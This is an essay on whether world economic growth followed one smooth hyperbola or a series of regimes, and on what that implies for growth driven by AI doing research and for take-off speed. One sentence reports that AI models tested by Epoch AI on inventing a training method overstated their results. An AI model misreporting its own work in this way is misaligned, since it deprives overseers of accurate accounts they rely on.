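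A series that accelerates smoothly will show breaks if we test it against constant growth, so those breaks alone are not evidence of separate regimes. To count against the single curve, a test has to take that curve as its null hypothesis and show that s or B changed.

### How the single curve does on its own terms

Roodman fitted the random-shock model to output from 10,000 BCE to 1700 and calculated how surprising the figure for 1820 was. The p-value was about 0.1, so output that high had about a one in ten chance under the model. The Industrial Revolution was therefore a mild surprise by 1820, which is not enough on its own to reject the model.

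The fuller check uses every observation. For each date, Roodman calculated the percentile at which actual output fell in the range that the model predicted from the previous date. If the model is right, the percentiles should be spread evenly from 0 to 100, and no percentile should help predict the next. The preferred fit passes the first test (p = 0.49), though Roodman warns that 35 observations may be too few to reveal a problem. It fails the second (p = 0.007), so its errors are serially correlated. Both fits that use yearly data after 1950 fail both tests.

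The percentiles rise steadily through 1820, 1870 and 1913. From 1960 they fall at every observation, because growth repeatedly did not speed up as predicted. Seven independent percentiles would fall in strict order by chance once in 5,040 tries. That figure somewhat overstates the evidence, because we noticed the pattern before calculating its probability, but the decline is still much harder to dismiss than the result for 1820.

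These percentiles come from a model fitted to the whole record. Roodman also calculated each one from a model fitted only to earlier observations. The fits for the earliest dates often failed because there were so few data, but from about 1500 they were stable and showed the same pattern more strongly.

Roodman wanted to find out whether the apparent revolutions could be noise around a simple acceleration. He concluded that within this model they could not, and that growth may be better described as episodic. He also gives significant weight to the possibility that all the episodes have already happened.

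An online essayist who forecasts AI progress from past phase transitions argued that we should expect these errors if growth comes in jumps, because a smooth curve will underestimate growth after a jump and then overestimate it when the expected singularity doesn't come. Christiano replied that the quality of institutions and the ease of making new discoveries also change slowly, so good and bad periods naturally last. Adding a parameter for how long they last might repair the curve. The essayist thought it dangerous to tune such a parameter to recent history and then use it to forecast the next 50 or 100 years.

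That fix would also make the two readings harder to tell apart, because if a favourable shock can last two centuries, a hyperbola with shocks can include a period much like an industrial regime.

### How several regimes do

Hanson's preferred model has eight parameters: a starting level and a growth rate for each of three modes, and a sharpness for each of the two transitions between them. Christiano is not surprised that a model with so many parameters can avoid the runs of errors found in Roodman's model, which has four.

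Hanson's model fits better than its extra parameters alone would explain. Its squared errors are about 35 times smaller than those of the simple hyperbola he used for comparison. If his 54 observations had independent errors, the better fit would improve the model's score on the information criterion by about 190 points, and the penalty for five extra parameters would offset only 20 of them.

The missing error model is a more serious problem. Hanson noticed that the largest misses were swings lasting roughly 500 to 1,500 years, so the errors in neighbouring observations are not independent. If the 54 observations hold only as much information as ten independent ones, the gain falls to about 35 points and the deduction to 12. Hanson's model would still win, but this compares it only with a hyperbola that has no lasting shocks.

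The same calculation barely distinguishes between Hanson's own two models. His preferred model has 8.5% less squared error than the sum of four exponentials, with the same number of parameters. This gives it an advantage of five points if all the errors are independent, and about one point if only ten are. The two models still differ on how quickly industry doubles, with a doubling time of 6.3 years in one and 15 years in the other.

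Hanson's accurate forecast of twentieth-century growth tested his model on data outside the fit, but it was a single forecast from one date. It also used the version of DeLong's series that includes extra growth for new kinds of goods. Output rose 37-fold over the century in that version and roughly 17-fold in Roodman's series.

Christiano also objects that three exponentials fit the period since 1500 badly, even though that period has the best data. He points out that Hanson's industrial mode grows by about 12% a year, while Britain was growing by less than 1% when its Industrial Revolution began. A new exponential that started in Britain and spread would have looked quite different. Garfinkel replied that nobody should expect a transition to look like the sum of two exponentials, especially across a whole world that industrialised unevenly. The essay's author agreed, and thought that Hanson's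 model puts the industrial takeover as late as 2020 because it has to account for that spread.

This defence keeps the idea of regimes but provides no model to test. The essay therefore sketches one with five parameters. One sets how many doublings a phase tends to last, and two describe how much faster each phase is than the one before. The other two set the size of yearly shocks and the smoothness of transitions. Roodman's model has four parameters, or five if Christiano adds one for lasting shocks. But we have seen only two jumps between phases, which is very little data for estimating both their typical size and how much they vary.

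Economists have also built models that generate their own regimes. Day and Walter's *Economic Growth in the Very Long Run* simulates an economy that can switch between phases or collapse as its population, technology and social infrastructure interact. It derives the probabilities of these switches and of different kinds of history. A model like this could in principle supply the step-change view with the error process that Hanson's model lacks.

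### Six centuries of British output

Britain has far better data for a break test than the world does. Crafts and Mills (2016), in *Six Centuries of British Economic Growth*, analysed the annual estimates behind Broadberry's table and extended them to 1913. They fitted straight lines to the logarithm of each series, so each line represents a constant growth rate. They let the rate change at a few dates and modelled the Black Death separately.

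| Series | Dates of breaks | Yearly growth in each segment |
|---|---|---|
| Total output, after the Black Death | 1476, 1781 | −0.15%, 0.60%, 2.04% |
| Output per person | 1663, 1707, 1822 | 0.03%, 0.84%, 0.27%, 1.03% |
| Industrial production | 1446, 1781 | −0.34%, 0.67%, 2.66% |

Britain's total output appears to have grown in steps. It rose about sixfold between 1476 and 1781. On a hyperbolic curve with B at 0.55, growth would have become 2.7 times as fast over that period, but a constant rate of 0.6% a year fits well. This is good evidence against a separate hyperbola for Britain and weaker evidence against one for the world.

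The dates are less certain than they appear in the table. Crafts and Mills chose them by eye, starting from Broadberry and colleagues' account of the period, because the automatic methods assume that errors are unrelated from year to year, which is clearly false here. They calculated their margins of error as if the dates were known, so the margins are too narrow. In earlier work that Crafts and Mills discuss, Greasley, Madsen and Wohar imposed two breaks on the British estimates and put them in 1582 and 1853.

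A cubic curve fits total output after 1781 better than a straight line does, with growth peaking at 2.27% a year in 1857 and then declining. The fitted equation implies that growth jumped from about 0.6% to 1.4% in 1781, so nearly half of the rise to the peak was a step and the rest was gradual. The step may be partly artificial, because Crafts and Mills forced the fitted growth rate to be constant for the three centuries before it.

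They also found that within each segment, output tended to return to its trend after a shock, whereas in Roodman's model shocks carry forward. But when Crafts and Mills tested output per person since 1663 without the breaks in 1707 and 1822, shocks seemed to be permanent. We need to know where the breaks are to measure how long shocks last, and vice versa.

Crafts and Mills also tried a trend whose growth rate could change at any time. The standard error of that growth rate was about 0.8 percentage points, and growth never differed significantly between periods, even before and after the Industrial Revolution. The precise steps in the table therefore depend heavily on the assumption that the trend is made of straight lines. Steps fitted to world output would depend even more on such assumptions, because there are only a few dozen estimates of it, compared with the six centuries of annual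 data used here.

Christiano used the British results to ask the essay's author whether the transition had already happened by 1476. Growth of 0.6% a year doubles an economy in about 115 years, while other farming economies took more than a thousand. The author first placed the transition between the early seventeenth century and the end of the Napoleonic Wars, partly because output per person seems to break from its trend around the 1660s. But total output shows no such break, and the Civil War may have distorted the trend. The author then conceded that the British figures favour a smoother model. The figures count against one sharp transition, but they could still fit two smaller ones, the first partly a recovery from the plague.

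Other researchers question whether steady growth within an era means growth by a constant percentage. Philippon (2022), in *Additive Growth*, argues that productivity rises by a constant absolute amount, and that in the distant past this amount changed from one era to another. In the hyperbolic equation, B would then be −1 within each era, so percentage growth would fall until the next era began. Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026), in *Is Growth Additive?*, compare additive with exponential growth by a Bayesian method, which combines prior belief with the evidence. They find that the evidence favors the additive model even when they give it a low prior probability, and that it produces useful long-term forecasts while the exponential model does not. Their results concern productivity, not total output, but world output needs the same kind of comparison.

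### Naudé's date for the Industrial Revolution

*The Industrial Revolution Reconsidered* (Naudé, 2026) dates the start of industrialisation to about 1700 without a break test. It pools the figures for world output since the year 1, ignoring their order, and finds the threshold above which they best follow a power law, in which the share of figures larger than x falls as a fixed power of x. The best threshold is $871 billion, the figure for 1700.

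This method assumes that growth in the industrial era produces a power law. Hyperbolic growth does, unlike growth at a constant rate. If we record a hyperbolic economy's output at regular intervals, the figures follow a power law with an exponent, in Naudé's notation, of 1 + B. Naudé's exponent of about 1.6 would make B about 0.6, close to Roodman's estimate. The method therefore assumes something like a hyperbola after the starting date and looks for the point before which it no longer fits.

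A single hyperbola would follow the power law throughout, so a clear threshold in 1700 could be evidence for a change of regime. But the method finds a best threshold in any series, and Naudé reports no margin of error for the date. There are also few early dates to choose from, since Naudé's table of early output covers only the years 1, 1000, 1500, 1600 and 1700.

Naudé argues more broadly that industrialisation required at least six difficult steps, so output before 1700 should have grown roughly as the sixth power of time. The recorded figures give a power of 0.6. Naudé then calculates new figures for the years 2 to 1699 that give a power of six, but these follow from the theory and can't support it. The date of 1700 has better support from University of Cambridge research, cited in the same paper, on occupations in England and Wales. That research puts the main shift of workers from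 farming and similar work into manufacturing between 1600 and 1700.

### Evidence per year or per doubling

Christiano and Garfinkel could agree on every figure and still reach different conclusions, because Christiano measures the length of the record in doublings of output rather than years. The table shows how much difference this makes in Roodman's series.

| Period | Share of years | Doublings of output | Share of doublings |
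|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BCE–AD 1 | 83% | 5.6 | 36% |
| 1–1500 | 12% | 1.8 | 12% |
| 1500–1820 | 2.7% | 1.4 | 9% |
| 1820–1960 | 1.2% | 3.5 | 23% |
| 1960–2019 | 0.5% | 3.1 | 20% |

If every year counts equally, 95% of the evidence comes from before 1500, when growth was slow and showed no clear trend. The later acceleration then looks like a sudden step, and the slowdown since 1960 is too short to matter. If every doubling counts equally, less than half of the evidence comes from before 1500, and the rise in growth between 1500 and 1960 is spread over almost a third of the record. This makes the hyperbolic curve look much better, but the years since 1960, when growth fell, now provide a fifth of the evidence. Christiano accepts this and says that after decades of stagnation we should give more weight to the possibility that it will continue.

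The choice follows from the error process. In Roodman's equation, the typical shock grows with the square root of the underlying growth rate. An economy that grows a hundred times as fast has shocks ten times as large, so its growth in any one year is ten times as large relative to the noise. Averaging the slow economy's growth over a hundred years gives the same improvement, so one year in the fast economy provides as much evidence as a hundred in the slow one, and every doubling provides the same amount. The form of the equation therefore settles the dispute in Christiano's favour, regardless of the data.

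Roodman's data suggest a different rule, that yearly shocks to growth have stayed about the same size while growth has risen. Since 1950, world growth in a given year has typically differed from its average by 1.4 percentage points. The century averages from 500 to 1700 differ by 0.13 points, which is about what independent yearly shocks of 1.3 points would produce. If so, recent doublings should count for more than ancient ones, and the slowdown since 1960 is even stronger evidence against the curve. Allowing for the smoothing of the medieval figures would strengthen this conclusion, but it would be weaker if modern shocks last for decades.

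### A simulation that could separate the readings

Christiano suggested drawing ten random histories from a model like Roodman's and fitting Hanson's exponentials to them. He expected the simulated histories to look about as much like a sequence of exponentials as real history does. If so, Hanson's close fit would not be evidence for separate regimes. The essay's author planned to try the experiment.

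A fuller version would also run the other way, generating thousands of histories from a hyperbola with shocks and thousands from a regime model with shocks, and keeping those that roughly match real output in, say, AD 1 and 2019. It would reduce each history to the dates in the real record and add realistic errors, including the smoothing and copying found in the population atlas. We could then fit both models to every history and see how often the comparison favors the hyperbola when the hyperbola generated the history, and how often when the regime model did. If the results from the two sets of histories overlap heavily, even a large advantage for one model on the real data would prove little. Otherwise, we could use the real result to choose between the models.

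Christiano also proposed a forecasting contest, refitting both models every hundred years and scoring them on the probability they gave to the next century's growth. He guessed that the hyperbola would win. The essay's author thought that might be true but cared more about how likely output is, after taking T years to double, to grow more than eightfold in the next T years.

Christiano doubted that the models could be scored against history on that question, because the answer is no with at most one exception. The essay's author counted two exceptions, one for each transition. In Roodman's series, with gaps filled at constant growth rates, the answer is yes for starting dates from about AD 700 to 1140 and from about 1310 to the early 1870s. Before industrialisation, output usually took so long to double that the next T years reached into the industrial era. Between about 1140 and 1310 the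 last doubling had been quicker, so the next T years ended before output had grown eightfold. The two periods with a yes cover about a thousand years of starting dates, but they count as little more than one observation because they all reflect the same acceleration. The only other candidate, the transition to farming, depends on guesses about population before 10,000 BCE.

Nobody seems to have published the results of either the simulation or the contest.

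## Growth since 1960: a broken feedback loop or a different regime

One explanation for why growth stopped accelerating is that the ideas feedback loop broke. The loop needs extra output to become extra people, but since about 1960 most of the extra output has become higher incomes instead. World output in 2019 was 8.8 times its 1960 level, enough to support about 26 billion people at 1960 incomes, but the population was only 7.7 billion. The other explanation is that industrial economies have a typical growth rate of their own, which much of the world had reached by 1960.

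### How the loop broke

Christiano holds the first view, as does the blogger Scott Alexander, who developed it in conversation with him. In their account, output first began to grow faster than people can multiply, so incomes had to rise even if total output was still on its old curve. Since 1960, population would have had to grow by 3.7% a year to keep up with output, but it has never grown by much more than 2%. Then richer parents chose to have fewer children. Roodman cites United Nations figures of 4.97 births per woman in the early 1950s and 2.47 in the late 2010s. Industrial economies still turned output into more tractors and looms, which can replace workers but can't invent anything.

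The second stage has better support than the first. Alexander dates England's escape from Malthusian conditions to about 1650. But in Broadberry's figures, the population barely changed between the 1650s and 1700, while total output grew by 0.78% a year. A healthy population can grow much faster than that. Plague and late marriage held the population down, so the rise in English incomes was not caused by output growing faster than people could reproduce.

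Slower population growth accounts directly for roughly three-quarters of the slowdown in world output growth since about 1960. Around 1960, output grew by 4.7% a year and population by about 2%. The figures for 2026 are 3.1% and 0.83%, so growth in output per person has fallen only from about 2.7% to 2.3%. It is harder to explain why output growth did not rise to the 15% that the hyperbolic curve predicted from 1960.

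Population alone can't explain that, because there are now 2.7 times as many people as in 1960. If more people always meant proportionally faster progress, technology would be advancing 2.7 times as fast as it was then. Something must also have made each person's contribution smaller.

Yakovenko puts the break later than Alexander, after 2000, because he looks at total population instead of its growth rate. He replaces the singularity with a smooth peak of 8.23 billion people in 2030. By the United Nations' count, the world had already passed that figure by July 2026. (His own data, from the World Bank, run slightly lower.)

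### Steady growth from a growing population

Kremer's equation for ideas shows what happens once population stops responding to output. It gives the growth rate of technology as

a = g·P^ψ·A^(φ−1)

where P is population, A is technology and g is research productivity. If population grows at a steady rate n, the extra people push a up by a proportion ψn each year. If φ is below 1, the growth of technology pushes a down by a proportion (1−φ)a, because each further percentage gain is harder to make. When a is high, the second effect is larger and progress slows. When a is low, progress speeds up. The two effects balance at

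a = ψn/(1−φ)

Growth is then exponential, and its rate no longer depends on the size of the economy. If ψ is 1 and population grows by 1% a year, technology grows by 1.7% a year when φ is 0.4, as Kremer estimated. It grows by only 0.3% a year when φ is −2.1, the value Roodman derives from Bloom and colleagues' study of American research. Output per person grows somewhat faster than technology because people also accumulate more machines.

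The lower value of φ means that ideas are getting much harder to find. Each doubling of technology then multiplies the research effort needed for the same percentage growth by 8.6. Countries have partly kept up by employing a larger share of their people as researchers, but that share can't rise forever.

If the number of researchers stops growing, technology keeps improving, but more slowly. If it starts out growing 1% a year, its growth rate after fifty years falls to about 0.8% with a φ of 0.4, or about 0.4% with a φ of −2.1. Without AI, the broken-loop account therefore predicts that growth will gradually decline as population levels off, unless research becomes more productive. In the companion article published by Open Philanthropy, Roodman notes that earlier slowdowns each ended in a burst of innovation, such as the European Enlightenment, and that the current one could too.

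Better education might also keep the loop going with fewer children. In Roodman's simulated economy, as technology improves, a given amount of output adds less to population and correspondingly more to education, and the economy still explodes. But a doubling of technology in the simulation makes output only 7% less effective at raising population, whereas actual population growth fell by more than half while output multiplied. The simulation therefore shows that the loop can continue with smaller families, but not that it continued through a decline as large as the actual one.

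### Computers that do research

AI could close the feedback loop without more births. Output would fund computers that run AI systems to do research, and the resulting ideas would raise output.

Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, sets out a simple version that covers only the improvement of AI itself. Suppose AI does all the research, and let A measure how efficiently it uses computing power. The amount of research labour is then the computing power C multiplied by A. Putting C·A in place of population in the equation for ideas gives

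dA/dt = g·C^ψ·A^(ψ+φ)

Even if C stays constant, growth is hyperbolic when ψ + φ is above 1. Each improvement adds to the research workforce, and the condition holds when that gain outweighs the growing difficulty of finding the next improvement.

With ψ = 1 and a φ of −2.1, the sum is −1.1, far too low for explosive growth. But that φ describes research across the American economy, and AI software may be easier or harder to improve. Computing power is also unlikely to stay constant. If C grows at a rate c, the same equation with these exponents gives steady growth of c/2.1, so 20% more computing power each year would improve efficiency by 9.5% a year. Growth could be very fast without being explosive, because computing power can grow faster than the human population.

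Ord points out that this models an explosion in the amount of AI labour, not in intelligence. The AI systems could also work on becoming more intelligent, so he treats the result as something like a lower bound.

For the whole economy, Roodman's model gives a more general condition. Let S be the share of production that comes from inputs output can buy, such as machines. If output rises by 1%, those inputs eventually rise by 1% too, which adds S% to output. Research spending also rises by 1%, which eventually improves technology by 1/(1−φ)%. Growth explodes if the two effects together return more than the original 1%:

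S + 1/(1−φ) > 1

If people can buy more of every conventional input, S is 1 and the condition holds for any φ below 1, however hard ideas are to find. The condition fails only if enough of production depends on an input that higher output does not increase. People have been the most important such input since birth rates fell.

In Roodman's model, steady growth is possible only when at least one input grows at a rate that doesn't depend on output. The whole economy can then settle into growing at a multiple of that rate. The table shows the steady growth rate for different values of labour's share. It assumes that population grows by 1% a year, that output can be invested in every input except population, and that φ is −3, Roodman's estimate from American research spending.

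| Share of production that depends on people | Steady growth of output |
|---|---|
| 60% | 1.7% a year |
| 50% | 2.0% |
| 40% | 2.7% |
| 30% | 6% |
| 26% | 26% |
| 25% or less | no steady rate: growth explodes |

Replacing people in a third of their work, which lowers the share from 60% to 40%, adds only one percentage point to growth. Most of the effect comes just before the threshold. The exact threshold is unreliable. With a φ of 0.2, which Roodman derives from the fit to world output since 10,000 BCE, growth should explode even if people do all the work, as long as money can buy research. Growth has not exploded, so either φ is lower now or research still depends more on the number of people than on money.

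The idea that machines could complete the feedback loop is decades older than these models. Ord describes a 1985 calculation by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff. If computers double in speed every two years and then take over the research that makes them faster, the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on, so speed becomes infinite four years after the start.

*Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) traces its approach to a 2019 paper by Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones, which treated AI as the latest stage of automation. In that paper, growth can explode if AI takes over all tasks in both production and research, but a few remaining human tasks may hold growth back.

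Davidson's 2021 report reached similar conclusions from a range of growth models. As Cold Takes summarises it, most of these models imply explosive growth if AI does all the work in research and production, and automating research alone would probably be enough. Growth would begin to speed up earlier if automation moved faster than it has in the past. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu also argued in 2023 that explosive growth was possible. Since then, the debate has mostly been about bottlenecks.

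### A regime with its own speed

The second account explains steady growth since the nineteenth century without a broken feedback loop. Income per person in the United States has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years, according to *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026). World growth rose until the 1960s because industry spread and populations boomed, then fell as both trends slowed. Growth in an industrial economy depends on how quickly people can learn, invest and adopt new methods, while in a farming economy it depended largely on land.

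An economy run by AI would face different constraints. If machines did all the work, the economy would grow as fast as its stock of machines:

growth = share of output invested ÷ machinery needed per unit of output − depreciation

With the values in Jones and Tonetti's model, this is 0.20/2.5 − 0.05, or 3% a year. An economy without workers would therefore grow no faster than the current economy if its machines were no more productive than current ones. To double every two years with the same investment, it would need machines that produced five times as much for the same cost. This calculation does not use the scale exponent B.

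The new economy then settles at a constant growth rate, and so becomes a new regime, if the productivity of machines reaches a limit. If research keeps making machines more productive, growth keeps accelerating, as in the first account. The two accounts of AI therefore differ mainly on how long machines can keep improving at making machines.

Hanson's version of the second account estimates the next growth rate from the size of past jumps. Even with a doubling time of two years, which he calls slow, a new mode lasting twenty doublings would end after forty years and multiply output about a million times. Cold Takes concedes there is no strong reason to expect growth modes to follow a pattern.

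The two accounts differ on how slower population growth should affect growth in output per person before AI has much effect. If the feedback loop broke, growth in output per person should eventually fall too, whereas it could stay near 2% if industrial growth is a different regime. Since 1960, population growth has fallen by more than half and growth in world output per person by only about a sixth, which slightly favours the second account. But much of the recent growth came from poorer countries adopting existing technology, and the rising share of people in research may have postponed the decline that the first account predicts.

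The two accounts also differ on whether past growth can help predict growth with AI. If AI workers simply replace the missing people in Kremer's loop, B may give a rough idea of how quickly growth will accelerate. In the regime account, B can't be used to predict an AI economy's growth. Even in the first account, B is an imperfect guide, because its value from farming societies partly reflects scarce land and people's tendency to have more children when food was plentiful, and neither applies to computers in the same way.

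Cold Takes argues that if history turned out to be a series of separate growth modes, the overall case for explosive growth would be somewhat weaker, but the theoretical case would survive. This seems right, because Roodman's condition depends on which inputs output can buy in the future, and we can assess that without knowing the population in AD 1.

### Tasks that AI cannot do

The threshold in the table assumes that machines can make up for a shortage of people fairly easily. Jones and Tonetti think they can't. In their model, production needs many different tasks, and a huge amount of one does little to make up for a shortage of another. They call the tasks in shortest supply "weak links". Jones gives the example of desktop computers. Their users have 100 million times as many transistors as people could use in the 1970s, but are not 100 million times as productive, because they still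 have to decide what to calculate.

The key number is the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one task can make up for another. If AI did tasks that account for a share s of the economy with infinite productivity, and nothing else changed, output would be multiplied by

(1/(1−s))^(σ/(1−σ))

Software is about 2% of American output, so with σ at 0.5, making it infinitely productive would raise output by only 2%. Jones and Tonetti put the work that people could do remotely on a computer at about a third of the economy. Infinite productivity there would raise output by just under a fifth with σ at 0.3, the value they prefer, and by half with σ at 0.5. With σ at 0.75, output would more than triple. These are one-time gains and exclude effects on the pace of invention.

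To include that effect, Jones and Tonetti build a model in which automation produces more ideas, which lead to more automation. The number Φ (capital phi) measures the strength of this loop. If Φ is below 1, income per person eventually grows at Φn/(1−Φ). If Φ is above 1, growth explodes. The table shows their two main cases. In the first, the automation of American business continues as it has since 1950. In the second, machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry.

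| | Past automation continues | Everything improves like computers |
|---|---|---|
| Φ | 0.95 | 2.06 |
| Growth in income per person at the start (2020) | 2% | 4.2% |
| Later growth | 2.5% in 2075 | 6.1% in 2030, 9.6% in 2040 |
| Eventual result | 19% a year, after a very long time | infinite income before 2060, unless some tasks always need people |

Weak links delay the explosion in the second case. A simple hyperbola with the same Φ and starting growth would reach infinity in 23 years, but the model takes about 40. If 3% of tasks always need people, income stays finite and growth eventually falls to the rate at which people get better at those tasks, which Jones and Tonetti put at 0.5% a year.

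The second case starts too high, at 4.2%, about twice the usual American rate. The first is uncertain because Jones and Tonetti estimated the speed of past automation by asking ChatGPT which tasks machines had taken over and when, which they call a "heroic measurement". By their approximate formula, a rise in the automation rate from 1.7% to 1.8% a year would push Φ above 1. Whether growth explodes in the very long run therefore depends on a difference far too small for this method to measure. The forecast for the next fifty years is less sensitive to it, because growth speeds up slowly on either side of the threshold.

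*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) attributes most of the disagreement about AI and growth to weak links, which economists take much more seriously than AI researchers do. For example, *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (Bayesian Investor, 2026) predicts growth of at least 30% by 2040, because it expects automation to come earlier than Jones and Tonetti assume even in their fastest case.

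The historical record can't settle this. Past machines took over particular tasks while people moved to other tasks, and that experience supports a low σ. An AI that could learn any remaining task would remove the weak links, and nothing in the data since 1950 resembles that. But some of Jones and Tonetti's examples, such as looking after a confused patient at night or rewiring an old building, also require capable robots.

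### Slow experiments and scarce energy

Research takes time even when thinking is abundant. AI developers have to train a new model before it can help with the next one, and making a new chip requires a factory. Ord calls the time for one cycle of the feedback loop the generation time, and proves that output can't become infinite by a finite date unless the generation time shrinks towards zero quickly enough.

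Suppose a quantity starts at 1 and grows at a rate equal to its own square. If it grows continuously, it reaches infinity after one unit of time. If it instead grows once per unit of time, by the square of its current value, it goes from 1 to 2, then 6, 42, 1,806 and about 3.3 million, but it never becomes infinite. A minimum time for experiments therefore rules out a singularity but not an enormous acceleration. How much it slows growth depends on how long each round of experiments takes and how much it achieves.

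Energy could limit growth in the same way as labour. Roodman's condition applies to any input that more output can't increase, whether people, land or electricity. With φ at −3, growth explodes only if all such inputs together account for less than a quarter of production. Energy's share today is much smaller than that. But if weak links matter, a scarce input takes a growing share of spending as everything else becomes plentiful, so energy's present share is a poor guide to whether it will limit growth.

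Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, considers a stall of this kind unlikely. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*, the company lists energy and chip shortages among the things that could stop AI progress, but sees no sign of a slowdown so far. This is reasonable evidence about the next year or two, but weak evidence about a world economy growing at 30% a year, which would need to double its power supply every two or three years unless it used energy much more efficiently.

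### How much research AI does now

AI companies already use their models for a good part of their own research. Campbell (2026) reports in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* that Anthropic estimated Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. People still supervised the work, and Anthropic used its own models' ratings to decide whether Claude had led it, so the rise is more informative than the exact level.

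AI's share of the work does not directly measure how much faster research gets. Under Amdahl's law, a rule from computer science, the parts of a process that are not sped up limit how much faster the whole can go. If the 26% took no time and everything else took as long as before, research would be only 1.35 times as fast. To double the speed, AI would have to make half of the work instantaneous. This is roughly consistent with Anthropic's statement in August that AI had made its research significantly faster but probably not twice as fast, as reported in Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026).

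The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Claude already produces code so quickly that the people who review it at Anthropic have become the bottleneck.

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol carried out the final stage of a smaller model's training by itself, from fairly vague instructions, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model*. This is a direct example of AI helping to build AI, but OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) states that neither model reached the company's "High" threshold for AI self-improvement.

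Tests of complete research projects show more clearly what is missing. The research group Epoch AI asked models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had never seen. In the human method, a model learns from its earlier mistakes. Owen and Bye (2026) report in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* that the best attempt, by GPT-5.6 Sol, achieved 15% of the human method's gain, despite experiments that used thousands of dollars' worth of computing. Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. The models also overstated their results. Two newer models did better, but they already knew about the method, so their results are weaker evidence that models can invent such methods.

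Huxiu's *别想了，AI还不能帮你做研究* (2026), a Chinese repost of an article from the publisher of *Nature*, describes another approach, tried by Sayash Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton. They gave an AI system the research questions behind two human papers, one on controlling a chatbot's personality and the other on detecting faults in a type of neural network. The system had six days and $3,000 of computing for each paper. The researchers who wrote the papers scored its results 2 and 1 out of 6.

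The system, built on Claude Opus 4.8, ran hundreds of experiments without getting stuck and caught its own fabrications. But it settled on a hypothesis too early, did not go back when a method failed, and left much of its time and computing budget unused. Some experts blamed the software around the model for giving it too little guidance, and thought a stricter set-up would fix part of the problem.

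Each of these tests covers only one or two projects, and models improve quickly. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) found that the best models in October scored 65% on average on a wider range of everyday work at Epoch AI, including planning research and designing graphics. Together, these results suggest that AI does much of the engineering in research well but is weaker at choosing what to try and recognising when it has failed.

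In Jones and Tonetti's terms, those judgements are the weak links in research, and they matter more than the amount of code AI writes. By Amdahl's law, if AI made 90% of research instantaneous and people did the rest at their present pace, research would speed up at most tenfold. The closed loop requires the amount of research to depend on computers alone, which would happen only if AI could also do the last tenth.

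## Would an AI-driven acceleration be smooth or sudden?

If AI could do that last tenth of research, growth might speed up a great deal, and it would matter how much notice people got. The shape of past growth does not settle whether the acceleration would be smooth or sudden, because even a single smooth curve can climb very fast, and a step can take centuries, as the industrial one did.

### Christiano's test

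In this debate, "take-off" means AI's shift from having a small influence on the world to having an overwhelming one. AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020) quotes a measure of its speed that Christiano proposed in 2018. Take-off is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles, and fast otherwise. Similarly, in a slow take-off an eight-year doubling comes before a two-year one.

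Output that doubles in four years grows by 19% a year, about six times as fast as now, so even a "slow" acceleration would be very fast by today's standards. To count as slow, it only has to include a few years of growth at roughly that rate before growth becomes much faster still.

### What a hyperbola implies

On a hyperbolic curve, doubling output multiplies the growth rate by 2^B, so each doubling takes 2^(−B) times as long as the one before. Working backwards, a doubling that takes one year must follow one that took 2^B years. The four years before the first one-year doubling contain a complete doubling if

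2^B ≤ 4, which means B ≤ 2

With B at 0.55, output grows 4.4-fold in the four years before the first one-year doubling, and the doubling just before that one takes 1.46 years. Kremer's highest estimate of B for population, 1.43, also meets the test for a slow take-off. A noise-free version of the single curve therefore implies a slow take-off for any plausible B.

Even a smooth hyperbolic acceleration would soon feel fast. If growth starts at 3% a year, it takes 30 years to reach 6%, another 15 to reach 12%, then about 8 to reach 24% and 4 to reach 48%. Output grows 3.5-fold in each of these periods. Someone who worked for the first 45 years would see the growth rate quadruple, and the singularity would come 15 years after they retired.

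The early acceleration would also be hard to detect. On this curve, growth averages 3.3% in the first decade, 4.0% in the second and 5.1% in the third. Since 1950, annual world growth has typically differed from its average by 1.4 percentage points. If yearly shocks are independent, the difference between two decades' average growth rates therefore has a standard error of about 0.6 points. The acceleration would not stand out clearly until the third decade, when half the time to the singularity would have passed.

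Random shocks are unlikely to turn this slow take-off into a fast one. When growth on the curve reaches 15% a year, a four-year doubling is already under way. In Roodman's model, which probably exaggerates modern shocks, their standard deviation at that stage is about 15 percentage points a year. Growth would have to be about 3.5 standard deviations above its average for output to double in one year by chance.

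Shocks do make the date of an explosion uncertain, however close it is. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) models AI research in which improvements arrive at random, each multiplies the AI's capability by the same factor, and a more capable AI finds them faster. Without randomness, capability would follow a hyperbola with an exponent of 0.39. Randomness does not change whether capability explodes, but it spreads the possible dates over a constant fraction of the time remaining. If each improvement raises capability by 10%, the paper's formulas give a standard deviation of 14% of the expected wait, or about sixteen months for an explosion expected in ten years and seven weeks for one expected in a year.

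Li and colleagues also calculate how soon an ideal observer could tell acceleration from steady exponential growth. This observer sees every improvement, and knows both the starting rate and how fast the rate would rise if progress were accelerating. If each improvement is 10% and the chance of error either way is 5%, the observer needs about 29 improvements by their formula. By then, capability has grown 15-fold and about two-thirds of the expected time to the explosion has passed. With improvements of 1%, the observer could tell earlier, when capability had grown less than fourfold. Real observers know much less. If they are also unsure whether the exponent is above zero, the average waiting time becomes infinite, even counting only the cases in which an explosion is certain.

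Growth can also accelerate without leading to a singularity. Ord points out that if capability grows at a rate proportional to its own logarithm, it eventually grows faster than any exponential but never becomes infinite. If world output followed this rule, its growth rate would rise by a constant percentage each year. The take-off would then be slow by Christiano's test unless the growth rate nearly doubled every year. A steadily rising growth rate would therefore not be enough to show that a singularity lay ahead.

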